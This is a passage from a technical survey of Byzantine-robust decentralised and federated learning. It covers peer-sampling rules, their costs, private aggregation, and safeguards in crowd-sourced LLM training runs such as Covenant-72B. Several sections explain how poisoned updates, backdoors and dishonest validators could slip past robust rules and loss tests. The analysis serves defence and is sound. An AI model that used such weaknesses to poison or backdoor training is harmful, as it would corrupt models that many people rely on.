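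Peng and colleagues recommend averaging when the agents' data differ enough, or when the disturbance from false labels is no larger than the differences between honest agents. Agents can't easily check the second condition, because measuring the disturbance requires knowing who is poisoned. They may know from the task whether their data are very different, for example if each hospital in a network treats a different disease.

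### When an agent may send anything

These results don't cover an agent that sends arbitrary models. Such an agent has no finite A, so the bound for averaging no longer limits the error. As the earlier examples showed, one constant model can then take over a whole network. The fan network would be especially vulnerable, since its hub reaches every honest agent directly.

The choice of rule therefore depends on what an attacker can control. An attacker needs access only to an agent's training data to flip labels, but must change the agent's software or its messages to send a false model. If a trusted party controls the software but users supply the labels, the milder assumption that attackers can only corrupt labels may be reasonable. Peng and colleagues give the example of a secure email system in a government or university, where hostile users can mark spam as harmless but may not be able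 to do much else.

Even then, the attacker may choose labels more cleverly. One attack in the server study always assigned the label to which the current model gave the lowest probability, and averaging still did best with separate classes. But the decentralised study mainly covers attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. An attacker may instead plant a backdoor, which makes the model give wrong answers only for certain inputs. A model with a backdoor can be as accurate as a clean one on ordinary test images, so these experiments provide little evidence about that danger.

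### Are worst-case attackers realistic?

Research on robust rules usually assumes Byzantine agents, and some researchers object that this leads people to use protection they don't need. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), by Shejwalkar and colleagues, made this objection about commercial federated learning. There, a server may coordinate a very large number of phones or other devices, and an attacker has to corrupt many of them to control even a small share. According to Peng and colleagues' summary, the paper found that plain averaging was robust to poisoning when fewer than 0.1% of the devices were corrupted.

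The limit of δA on the error explains why such a small share of corrupted devices matters little if they only have false labels. At 0.1%, the limit on the squared error is 10,000 times lower than at 10%. A robust rule could then easily do more harm than the attacker by discarding unusual honest users.

Later work has supported part of this objection. The server study by Peng and colleagues added proofs and tested shares of 10% to 30%, well above the level in *Back to the Drawing Board*. The proofs and tests covered only false labels, so they do not show that averaging would withstand the same share of Byzantine agents.

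The argument about backdoors is older. Sun and colleagues asked in the title of a 2019 paper whether one can really backdoor federated learning, and a year later Wang and colleagues replied in theirs that one can. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences in federated learning, cites both papers and *Back to the Drawing Board*.

The objection is weaker for peer-to-peer networks, where one neighbour has far more weight than one device among thousands. In a ring with weights of one third, a neighbour can shift the average by a given amount with a modest deviation from the honest values, while one device among 1,000 would need a deviation over 300 times as large. A server could easily reject the device's message with a crude limit on size, but the neighbour's message may look like an ordinary difference between agents.

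Peer-to-peer networks are also often small. One corrupted agent among ten is 100 times the 0.1% share that *Back to the Drawing Board* considered, and a single corrupted agent falls below that share only in a network of more than 1,000 agents. Where anyone can join, an attacker may also run many agents at little cost.

This reply is weaker when an agent's only fault is false labels. The agent affects its neighbours first, but with symmetric weights and enough rounds, its gradient has a weight of at most 1/K in a network of K agents. This limit does not apply to an agent that can send arbitrary values.

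## The cost in messages and computation: learning from randomly chosen peers

Several of the strongest guarantees for robust rules hold only in a complete network, where K agents send K(K − 1) messages per round. That is 9,900 messages for 100 agents and about 10 billion for 100,000. Sparse networks need fewer messages, but an attacker who can choose which agents to corrupt can surround an honest agent with corrupted ones. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) addresses both problems with robust pull-based epidemic learning (RPEL), in which each agent fetches models from a few randomly chosen peers and chooses new ones every round.

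### One round of RPEL

In each round, an honest agent

1. computes a gradient, adds it to its momentum and takes a step against the momentum
2. picks s of the other K − 1 agents at random, all with equal probability, and fetches their models
3. applies a robust rule to these s models and its own, with the rule set to withstand b corrupted models.

In the experiments, the rule first replaces each of the s + 1 models with the average of the s + 1 − b models closest to it, then takes the trimmed mean of the results.

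Agents fetch models from their peers because, if senders chose the recipients, corrupted agents could send false models to every honest agent in every round. When the receiver chooses, corrupted agents can send models only to the agents that pick them. They could still slow down training by delaying their replies, but El Mrini and colleagues exclude this by assuming that all agents work in step and reply promptly.

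RPEL also assumes that any agent can contact any other equally easily, so a sensor that can reach only two others by radio cannot use it. To choose peers at random, an agent needs a list of all participants, and an attacker who can add many false names to that list can raise the share of corrupted participants.

### How many peers are enough

Suppose 10 of 100 agents are corrupted and each honest agent fetches 15 models. The number of corrupted models among the 15 follows a hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement:

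P(j corrupted) = C(10, j) · C(89, 15 − j) / C(99, 15)

Here C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. On average, an honest agent draws 1.5 corrupted models. Including its own, it holds 16 models, so it loses its honest majority if eight or more are corrupted. The probabilities of drawing eight, nine and ten corrupted models add up to about 1.5 in a million. But 90 honest agents draw 18,000 samples in 200 rounds, so the chance that an honest majority is lost at least once is about 2.6%.

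Fetching 14 models would be safer. The agent would then hold 15, including its own, and eight would still have to be corrupted to outnumber the honest ones, so the chance falls to 1.3%. If 20 of the 100 agents were corrupted, 15 peers would be far too few, and honest agents would lose their majority about 31 times during training.

The next table gives the smallest s that keeps the chance below 1% over 200 rounds when 10% of the agents are corrupted.

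| Agents | Peers per agent | Messages per round | Messages in a complete network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1,600 | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 24,000 | 999,000 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 300,000 | 100 million |
| 100,000 | 34 | 3.4 million | 10 billion |

The chance of a bad sample falls exponentially as s grows, while the number of samples grows only in proportion to the number of agents and rounds. In a large network, each agent therefore needs to sample only four or five more peers if the number of agents or rounds grows tenfold. The number of messages per round grows as K · log K instead of K².

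El Mrini and colleagues prove this growth rate with a formula that gives a much larger s than needed. For 100,000 agents and the same 1% risk, the formula requires 683 peers, while a sharper condition in their appendix requires 42. In practice, they simulate the draws and choose the smallest s that works. Their simulation suggested that 30 peers are enough for 100,000 agents, but with 30 peers the hypergeometric formula gives a 6% chance that at least one honest agent meets a corrupted majority at some point.

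### What the theorem requires

The convergence theorem covers non-convex losses with gradients that change at a limited rate. If no honest agent ever draws more than b corrupted models, the squared gradient of the average honest loss, averaged over T rounds, falls to the order of

√((b + 1)·σ² / ((s + 1)·T)) + (b + 1)/(s + 1) · ζ²

where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise and ζ² is again the mean squared heterogeneity. The first term shrinks with more training and the second does not. When b/(s + 1) is close to the corrupted share of the whole network, the second term matches the lowest error that any algorithm can guarantee, up to a constant. The added 1 allows for the fact that agents with different samples end up with different models even when nobody is corrupted.

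However, an honest majority in every sample is not enough for the theorem. Let κ again be the factor that limits a rule's squared error relative to the variance of the honest models. The proof needs

κ + 1/(s + 1 − b) < 1/6

and no rule can have a κ below b/(s + 1 − 2b). Even with the best possible rule, b must therefore be less than one eighth of the s + 1 models. If 10% of a very large network is corrupted, keeping every sample below one eighth takes thousands of peers, not 34. The number still grows only logarithmically with the size of the network, but the small samples that make RPEL attractive have no convergence guarantee.

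### Experiments with RPEL

El Mrini and colleagues tested such small samples in three main experiments.

| Task | Agents | Corrupted | Peers per agent | Most corrupted models expected in a sample | Messages per round | In a complete network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10 | 15 | 7 of 16 | 1,500 | 9,900 |
| MNIST | 30 | 6 | 15 | 6 of 16 | 450 | 870 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 3 | 6 | 3 of 7 | 120 | 380 |

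The corrupted agents tailored their messages to each target by reversing the sign of the update, using inner product manipulation, or using the "a little is enough" attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy came close to 75% under all three attacks, and fetching all 19 other models instead of six gave no clear improvement. The MNIST models also reached high accuracy.

These results suggest that the theorem's limit of one eighth is too strict. But they provide little evidence about the danger of an unlucky sample, because only the first experiment had enough corrupted agents to outvote the honest models in a sample. El Mrini and colleagues trained networks of at most 100 agents. For 100,000 agents, they simulated only the random draws of peers.

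RPEL also did better on MNIST than CS+, ClippedGossip and the sparse-network version of nearest-neighbour averaging, all run on fixed random networks with the same number of messages. Its advantage was especially clear with few messages and for the honest agent with the worst model. An agent in a fixed network may have mostly corrupted neighbours throughout training, whereas a bad sample of peers in RPEL lasts only one round. The comparison puts the older rules at some disadvantage, because the random networks did not have to meet the conditions for those rules' guarantees.

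### The work of combining models

An agent also has to process the models it receives. The table shows how the work grows for n models with d parameters each.

| Combination rule | Work grows with |
|---|---|
| Mean | n · d |
| Coordinate-wise median | n · d on average |
| Trimmed mean | n · log n · d |
| Geometric median | n · d for each iteration |
| Krum | n² · d |

By this measure, the median takes no more computation than the mean because, as *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) explains, an algorithm can find the middle value without sorting all the others. *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning* (2024) assumes full sorting in its figure for the trimmed mean. Krum compares every pair of models, as does the first stage of the rule used with RPEL. Small samples therefore save computation as well as messages, since 35 models require 595 comparisons, while an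 agent that received models from all 99 others would need 4,950.

Measurements on graphics processors match these formulas. In *Garfield* (2020), averaging up to 14 gradients of 10 million numbers each took about 8 milliseconds. The median took nearly as long, while the time for a version of Krum grew with the square of n. *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024) timed the rules on 25 to 100 models with 700,000 parameters each. The mean, median and trimmed mean were fastest, followed by centred clipping and the geometric median, and the Krum-type rules were slowest.

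The order can reverse for small models and few agents. In *SpectralKrum*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) combined ten models of about 10,000 parameters on an ordinary processor. Krum took 7 milliseconds, the median 29, the geometric median 76 and the trimmed mean 406. With ten models, Krum has only 45 pairs to compare. The gap between the median and the trimmed mean probably comes from how they were coded, since both can start by sorting the same numbers. An agent with ten neighbours therefore has little reason to avoid Krum because of computation time, though Krum's poor statistical efficiency is still a reason to avoid it.

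With 50 agents and larger models, the computation time becomes noticeable. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, measured about 8 seconds per combination for Krum on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 to 2.4 seconds for the geometric median. The geometric median's time also depends on the attack, because the number of iterations isn't fixed. On CIFAR-100, it rose from about 0.9 seconds to more than 10 when 30% of the agents used an attack called inner product manipulation, and training still failed.

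Zuo and colleagues reduce the computation by multiplying each gradient by a random matrix, which shortens it to 4,096 numbers and roughly preserves the distances between gradients. The rule calculates a weight for each agent from the shortened gradients and applies these weights to the full ones. On CIFAR-10, this cut Krum's time from 8 seconds to 0.07 with similar accuracy. The theoretical guarantee is looser than that result suggests. With 50 agents, 100 rounds and a 1% chance of failure, the part of the error floor due to corrupted agents could grow about 3.5 times. The method doesn't work for the median or the trimmed mean, which need the individual parameters.

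### Compressed messages

RPEL reduces the number of messages, but each one still contains a full model. Agents could also send only k of the d numbers, chosen at random, and the receiver could multiply them by d/k and fill the gaps with zeros. The result is right on average, but it adds differences between honest agents. Suppose two agents both have the gradient (1, 1) and each sends one of its two numbers. The receiver may reconstruct (2, 0) and (0, 2). Their average is still (1, 1), but because the honest messages differ, a robust rule is less able to tell an attacker's message from an honest one. If agents send 10% of their numbers, the variance from compression is nine times the squared length of the gradient.

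Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, avoid the artificial disagreement by having all agents send the same randomly chosen coordinates in each round. In the example, both gradients would arrive as (2, 0) or both as (0, 2). A central server then keeps a momentum for each agent, which smooths out the changes from round to round, and applies the robust rule to these momenta. After T rounds, the squared gradient is at most of the order of

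(d/k) / (T·(1 − κβ²)) + κζ² / (1 − κβ²)

where β² again measures how strongly heterogeneity grows with the gradient. If β is zero, compression affects only the first term and corruption only the second. Otherwise, a larger κ also increases the cost of compression, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that the two problems amplify each other. Within the theorem, this effect is small. It requires κβ² to be at most 1/7, so corruption can raise the first term by at most 17%.

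In experiments with ten honest agents and up to nine corrupted ones, stronger compression also required more rounds, and the increase was larger when more agents were corrupted. On MNIST, with agents sending at most 10% of their numbers, the method exceeded 92.5% accuracy after 250 rounds. The earlier method from *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning* (2023), in which each agent chooses its own coordinates, reached about 88.5%. When agents sent 30% of their numbers, the new method transmitted 89% fewer numbers than the earlier one to reach the same accuracy.

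Peers could agree on the coordinates by sharing a random seed, but the momentum is harder to adapt to RPEL. The server receives messages from the same agents in every round, while an RPEL agent usually fetches from different ones each time, so it has no history of their messages to smooth. RPEL agents also exchange models, which do not shrink towards zero during training as gradients can, so leaving out most of a model's numbers would cause a larger error.

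### Hiding the models that a rule must inspect

All these rules require access to individual models, which can reveal the data those models were trained on. Attackers have reconstructed training examples from gradients and worked out whether a particular record was in the training data. RPEL gives attackers many opportunities to do this, since any agent may request any other agent's model.

One defence is for each agent to add random noise to its model before sending it, but this spreads the honest models out and makes false ones harder to detect with a robust rule. Another is to combine the models under encryption and reveal only the result. This suits an average, which needs only addition, but comparing and sorting encrypted numbers is slow. In *PRoVeFL* (2026), a trimmed mean under encryption took 14 seconds for 50 agents and 161 seconds for 100, and Krum took more than 100 seconds for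 100 agents.

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sorting with a series of counts. To find the median of one parameter, the system announces a test value. Each agent privately compares its own value with the test value and answers 1 if its own is no larger, or 0 otherwise. If more than half of the agents answer 1, the median is at or below the test value; otherwise it is above. The next test value is the middle of the remaining range, so ten rounds narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width.

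Suppose four honest agents hold 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, a fifth agent is corrupted, and the search range is −4 to 4. The first test value is 0, and all four honest agents answer 0. Whatever the fifth answers, the count is at most 1, so the search narrows to 0 to 4. A corrupted agent can change each count by at most one, however extreme its model is.

Each agent splits its answer into random-looking shares and gives one to each member of a small committee. A few members cannot reconstruct the answer from their shares, but the whole committee can check that it is 0 or 1 and add it to other agents' answers. Committees pass their totals up a tree to a final committee, which adds a little noise to the overall count and reveals only the result. The method works if fewer than a quarter of all agents are corrupted.

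Touat and colleagues counted the numbers that each step of their implementation would send, but did not run it on a real network. With 10% of a million agents corrupted, the busiest agent would send and receive 1.99 terabytes to find the median of a single parameter in ten rounds. At one gigabit per second, the transfer alone would take over four hours. RPEL would need about 40 numbers per agent for the same parameter, but it would not hide them. The traffic in Touat and colleagues' method grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so using it to train even a small neural network is impractical.

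Compared with giving the whole calculation to one committee, Giskard still reduces the busiest agent's traffic by a factor of 722 when 1% of a million agents are corrupted, and by a factor of about 14 when 20% are. Its traffic grows by only a factor of five when the network grows from 1,000 to a million agents.

Privacy also limits the choice of rule. The median is less demanding for Giskard to compute than other robust rules, but it does badly when agents have very different data. In a test without encryption, 25 of 100 agents attacked MNIST classifiers with inner product manipulation. With very uneven data, Giskard's median reached 18% accuracy, the trimmed mean 47%, and a filter based on how the models vary together 97%. With nearly even data, all three reached at least 97%. The filter requires repeated calculations that are too demanding to carry out on shares.

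Giskard did better when privacy required noise, because it adds the noise to the counts rather than to each model. Touat and colleagues simulated 11,850 agents learning to recognise handwritten characters, with 24% of the agents corrupted. Under inner product manipulation, Giskard reached 63% accuracy. When agents added noise to their own models, the filter reached 16% and the median 10%. But the privacy guarantee in this comparison, ε = 100, is very weak. ε limits how much one agent's data can change the probability of any result, and a value of 100 lets that probability change by a factor of up to e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³.

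## Language models trained by strangers over the internet

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on strangers' computers. Anyone who joins such a run could send false updates, the threat robust rules are meant to counter, but the operators rely mainly on checking contributors or their work. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes one of the largest runs, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The contributors worked through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI work.

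Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants. They call this a lower bound because an account can change owners. But one person can hold several accounts, so there could be fewer than 70 independent contributors.

### How Covenant-72B combined updates

Contributors could join without approval by registering on the blockchain and giving others access to an online storage folder. To compete, they also needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, so the run was open mainly to people with expensive hardware.

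In each round, all contributors started from the same model. Each trained it for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes, on its own share of the text. Its update was the difference between the old model and its new one. To save bandwidth, each contributor sent only the 64 largest numbers in each block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This made the update about 146 times smaller than one with 32 bits for every number. The contributor saved what it had left out and added most of it to its next update.

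A participant called a validator scored the updates and chose at most 20 of them. Every contributor downloaded the chosen updates, scaled them relative to their median length, averaged them and applied the result to its model. All contributors used the same updates, so they ended the round with the same model.

Scaling long updates down to the median length stops one huge update from dominating the average. Suppose 19 updates have length 1 and the twentieth has length 1,000. In a plain average, the twentieth could move the model by 50. After scaling, it can move the model by only 0.05. A minority of long updates can't raise the median above the length of the longest honest update, so the limit is hard to manipulate. But scaling doesn't change an update's direction, so a corrupted contributor could still push the model slightly in the same harmful direction every round.

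### How the validator chose

The scoring system, Gauntlet, comes from an earlier run that trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe three kinds of test:

1. Quick checks establish whether an update arrived on time and in the right format, and whether the contributor's model still matches the validator's. For the last check, the contributor sends two numbers from each block of parameters.
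2. A loss test applies the update to the model as a small step and measures the loss on random text before and after.
3. A test for copying compares the improvement on text assigned to that contributor with the improvement on other text.

A participant that copies an honest update would pass the loss test, since the copy is as useful as the original. But the copier didn't train on its own assigned text, so its update should help no more on that text than on other text.

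Loss scores vary greatly from round to round, so the validator uses them only to rank the contributors it has just tested, and keeps a long-term rating for each contributor like those used in competitive games. It multiplies this rating by a running average of the contributor's results on assigned text. Each failed quick check cuts that average by a quarter, so five failures in a row leave 24% of it.

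In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator ran the loss test on only five contributors per round, while the average included the 15 with the highest scores. If the validator picks five of 25 contributors at random each round, a contributor has an 11% chance of going ten rounds without a test. An update's place in the average therefore depends mostly on its sender's record. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a contributor could send one harmful update before its score falls, and that the tests may miss some malicious behaviour altogether.

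The loss test in the published algorithm also ignores the size of an update because it uses only the sign of each number, so multiplying an update by 1,000 would not change its score. To address this, contributors in the earlier run scaled all updates to the same length before averaging them.

Several validators can score contributors on Bittensor, and the network combines their scores to set the payments. Each validator must deposit tokens, which it can lose for dishonest or faulty work. But in the earlier run, only the validator with the largest deposit supplied the list of updates to average. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report on the 72-billion-parameter run, says the leading validator had a similar role in maintaining the saved models that contributors use to catch up. That validator sometimes ran out of memory, and contributors could then fall out of sync.

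The system therefore depends on one participant much as federated learning depends on a server. A dishonest leading validator could fill the list with corrupted updates, and scaling them to equal length would not help. *PoGO* (2025) argues that dishonest participants can manipulate Bittensor's scores by colluding, but this objection concerns scores based on participants' opinions of each other. Gauntlet measures the loss directly, so colluders would have to cheat its tests or win over validators.

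### The bad contributions on record

On average, 24.4 contributors sent an update in each round of the Covenant run, and 16.9 of these updates entered the average. The difference of 7.5 can't be read as the number of cheats, because the limit was 20 updates per round and at least 4.4 would have been left out on average even if all had been perfect. Lidin and colleagues attribute exclusions to failed checks, low quality and suspected copying, among other causes, but give no separate figures. *Checkpoint-One* mentions contributors that fell out of sync or sent data at the wrong time, which could also happen to honest contributors.

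The earlier run provides some evidence of harmful updates. Lidin and colleagues observed that scaling updates to equal length greatly reduced the influence of Byzantine contributors, although they don't say how many there were or what they sent. They also simulated the rating system with three contributors. One worked normally, one trained on twice as much text, and one was three rounds behind. The ratings soon separated them, but none was trying to deceive the validator.

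The finished Covenant model answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's older Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters. Any bad updates that got through therefore did not ruin its general performance. This is weak evidence that the training could withstand a determined attacker, because there may not have been one. Contributors earned money for useful updates, and an attacker would have needed costly hardware to compete with them. A backdoor could also leave the score unchanged. Operators can report only the attacks they notice and may not publish all of those.

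### Checking the software instead

The company Pluralis checked contributors' software when they joined the training run for Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that 330 computers belonging to outside contributors took part between 14 May and 23 June 2026, with about 60 connected at a time. Most had consumer graphics cards, which are far too small to train the whole model, so Pluralis divided the model into seven stages. Outside contributors worked only on the middle five, and Pluralis kept the first and last.

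Each middle stage had about 15 copies on different computers, four of them belonging to Pluralis. Every copy took its own training steps. Every 20 steps, 5% of the stage's parameters were averaged across the copies, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps. Contributors sent their values, but only Pluralis' computers calculated the averages.

The computers took weighted averages without a robust rule. With 16 equal weights, the breakdown point would be 1/16. The actual weights depended on how many text samples each computer had processed since the last average, and in the published algorithm each computer counts its own samples. If nobody verifies the counts, a corrupted computer that reports a million samples while 15 others report 1,000 each would get 98.5% of the weight.

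A central service, the Authorizer, provided protection by checking each computer's hardware and connection and whether it was running unmodified software. It then issued a temporary digital pass, and other computers refused connections from any computer without one. The operators could exclude a misbehaving contributor by not renewing its pass. However, contributors still controlled their own machines, so this protection is only as reliable as the software check.

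The division into stages also creates a danger that robust averaging would not remove. A computer in the third stage receives intermediate results from the second stage and returns gradients that the second stage trains on. If it returns false gradients, honest computers in the earlier stages train on them and then contribute harmful parameters to their own stages' averages. A robust rule in those stages would receive the errors from many honest computers rather than from the one that caused them.

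The Authorizer rejected about 3.3 million requests to join, though one computer could send thousands of them. Of these rejections, 89% were because the run was full, and fewer than 0.5% were for reasons such as modified or outdated software, an unreachable computer or an invalid pass. Avraham and colleagues don't say how many were attempted attacks. Around step 40,000, many contributors left at once, which disturbed the training loss, but it recovered within a few thousand steps. This is good evidence that the system can withstand sudden departures, which are a much milder problem than false parameters.

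### Giving strangers work that is easy to check

Outside contributors helped train INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, by using the current model to write solutions to mathematics and programming problems (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025). A trusted group of computers then used these solutions to train the model by reinforcement learning, which avoided the need to average strangers' models.

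A contributor could cheat by using a smaller model, choosing easy problems or stopping answers early. To guard against smaller models, each contributor sent a compact record of the model's internal calculations along with its answers. Trusted validators could repeat the calculations up to 100 times faster than the contributor had produced the text, because a model can process a finished text all at once but must write a new one token by token. The validators checked a random selection of the work. They also checked that the problems matched a fixed random choice and that answers had not ended at an unlikely point. If a submission failed, the contributor lost part of its deposit and its place in the run.

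Such checks catch only the errors they test for. For instance, contributors also reported a reward for each answer, and validators checked that it was within the permitted range. The range check would not catch a reward of 1 for a wrong answer, because 1 is a permitted value.

### Clipping combined with random checks

An earlier design, from *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021), needs no trusted server or validator. It divides each gradient into as many parts as there are agents. Each agent combines everyone's versions of one part using centred clipping, which limits the harm a false gradient can do in one step, and sends the result back to all.

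Random checks then limit how often an agent can cheat. All agents have the same training data, and a public random number determines which examples each must use. Before the agents combine their gradients, each publishes a hash of its gradient, a short code that changes if the gradient does. After each step, the agents jointly draw random numbers to decide who will check whom. A checker recalculates the other agent's gradient and reports any mismatch with the hash. Since a checker may lie, all the other agents repeat the calculation after a report and ban whichever of the two was wrong. A similar check applies to agents that combine their part of the gradients incorrectly.

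Suppose 7 of 16 agents are corrupted and one random agent checks another in each step. Each attacker has a 1/16 chance of being checked, and the checker is honest with probability 9/15. An attacker therefore has a 3.75% chance of being caught each time it sends a false gradient, and can send about 27 on average before it is banned. Attacking less often delays the ban but doesn't raise this number. Gorbunov and colleagues use the same idea to prove that the model can reach any desired accuracy with enough training, because each attack has a limited effect and the expected number of attacks is finite.

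They tested the method by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 agents, 7 of them corrupted. The corrupted agents behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then used one of several attacks. The honest agents usually banned all seven within the next 150 steps. With strong clipping and one check per step, the model recovered from every attack except "a little is enough", which required two checks per step. When nobody attacked, strong clipping lowered final accuracy by only 0.6%. The method also let a language model, ALBERT-large, recover from several attacks.

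This is better evidence of resistance to attack than a successful public run, because the researchers knew who the attackers were and what they did. But the models were far smaller than those in the public runs. The design also requires that fewer than half the agents are corrupted and that everyone can see everyone else's training data, so hospitals with private records could not use it.

When new agents can join, one attacker could also join under many names and gain a majority. Gorbunov and colleagues propose that a newcomer compute correct gradients for many steps before any of its work counts. An attacker's influence then depends on its computing power, not on how many names it uses.

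### What checks and robust rules each miss

A robust rule compares an update with other updates, while a loss test measures how the update changes the model's loss. In the earlier example with five honest agents, four measured 10 and one measured 20. Trimming left all the models at 10, although the best shared model was 12. If the fifth agent proposes moving the model from 10 to 11, the average loss over all five measurements falls from 10 to 8.5. A validator with similar data would therefore accept the update that trimming discards. A validator that had only seen measurements of 10 would reject it, just as agents on the dumbbell rejected models trained on digits they did not have.

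| Problem | Checking contributions | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Most contributors are corrupted | Can still work if the checker is honest | Fails |
| Contributors copy an honest update | A test on assigned data may reveal it | Cannot tell copies from originals |
| An honest update comes from rare data | Accepts it if the test data include similar examples | May discard it |
| A trusted contributor suddenly sends a huge update | May miss it until the next check | Limits its effect at once |
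| The only checker is corrupted | Fails | Needs no checker |

A backdoor can pass both checks, because an update may lower the loss on ordinary text and stay close to the honest updates while teaching the model to respond wrongly to a rare phrase. Recalculating the gradient, as Gorbunov and colleagues do, would expose an update that did not come from the prescribed data, but not a backdoor already in those data.

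### How close these systems are to neighbourhood averaging

Covenant's contributors combined updates on their own computers. If we ignore the validator, each round resembles diffusion in a complete network, with a spectral gap of 1 and equal weights for the selected updates. But one validator chose the updates for everyone, whereas each agent in a sparse network decides how to treat its own neighbours. Pluralis-8B was closer to decentralised learning in that the copies of each stage differed between averaging steps, but Pluralis' own computers produced the averages. In Gorbunov and colleagues' design, all agents help combine the gradients and receive the same result.

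The guarantees for sparse networks therefore do not apply to any of these systems. For example, the condition 4b < λ₂ assumes that every honest agent applies CS+ to its neighbours' models. None of these systems uses CS+, and their safety depends instead on the validator, the software check or the agents' ability to repeat each other's work.

Loss tests would also be harder to use in a sparse network. When Lidin and colleagues let the contributors' models drift apart in an early version of Gauntlet, they found it difficult to tell whether a poor score came from a bad update or from a difference between the contributor's model and the validator's. In diffusion, agents' models normally differ, so every test would face this problem.

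More recent work moves partly towards direct exchange between contributors. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a September 2026 run of a 13-billion-parameter model in which contributors passed intermediate results directly to each other but still found each other through a central service. Pluralis also describes a method, tried on billion-parameter language models, that replaces exact averaging with gossip. The method copes better with failures, but this alone does not protect it from neighbours that send false models.
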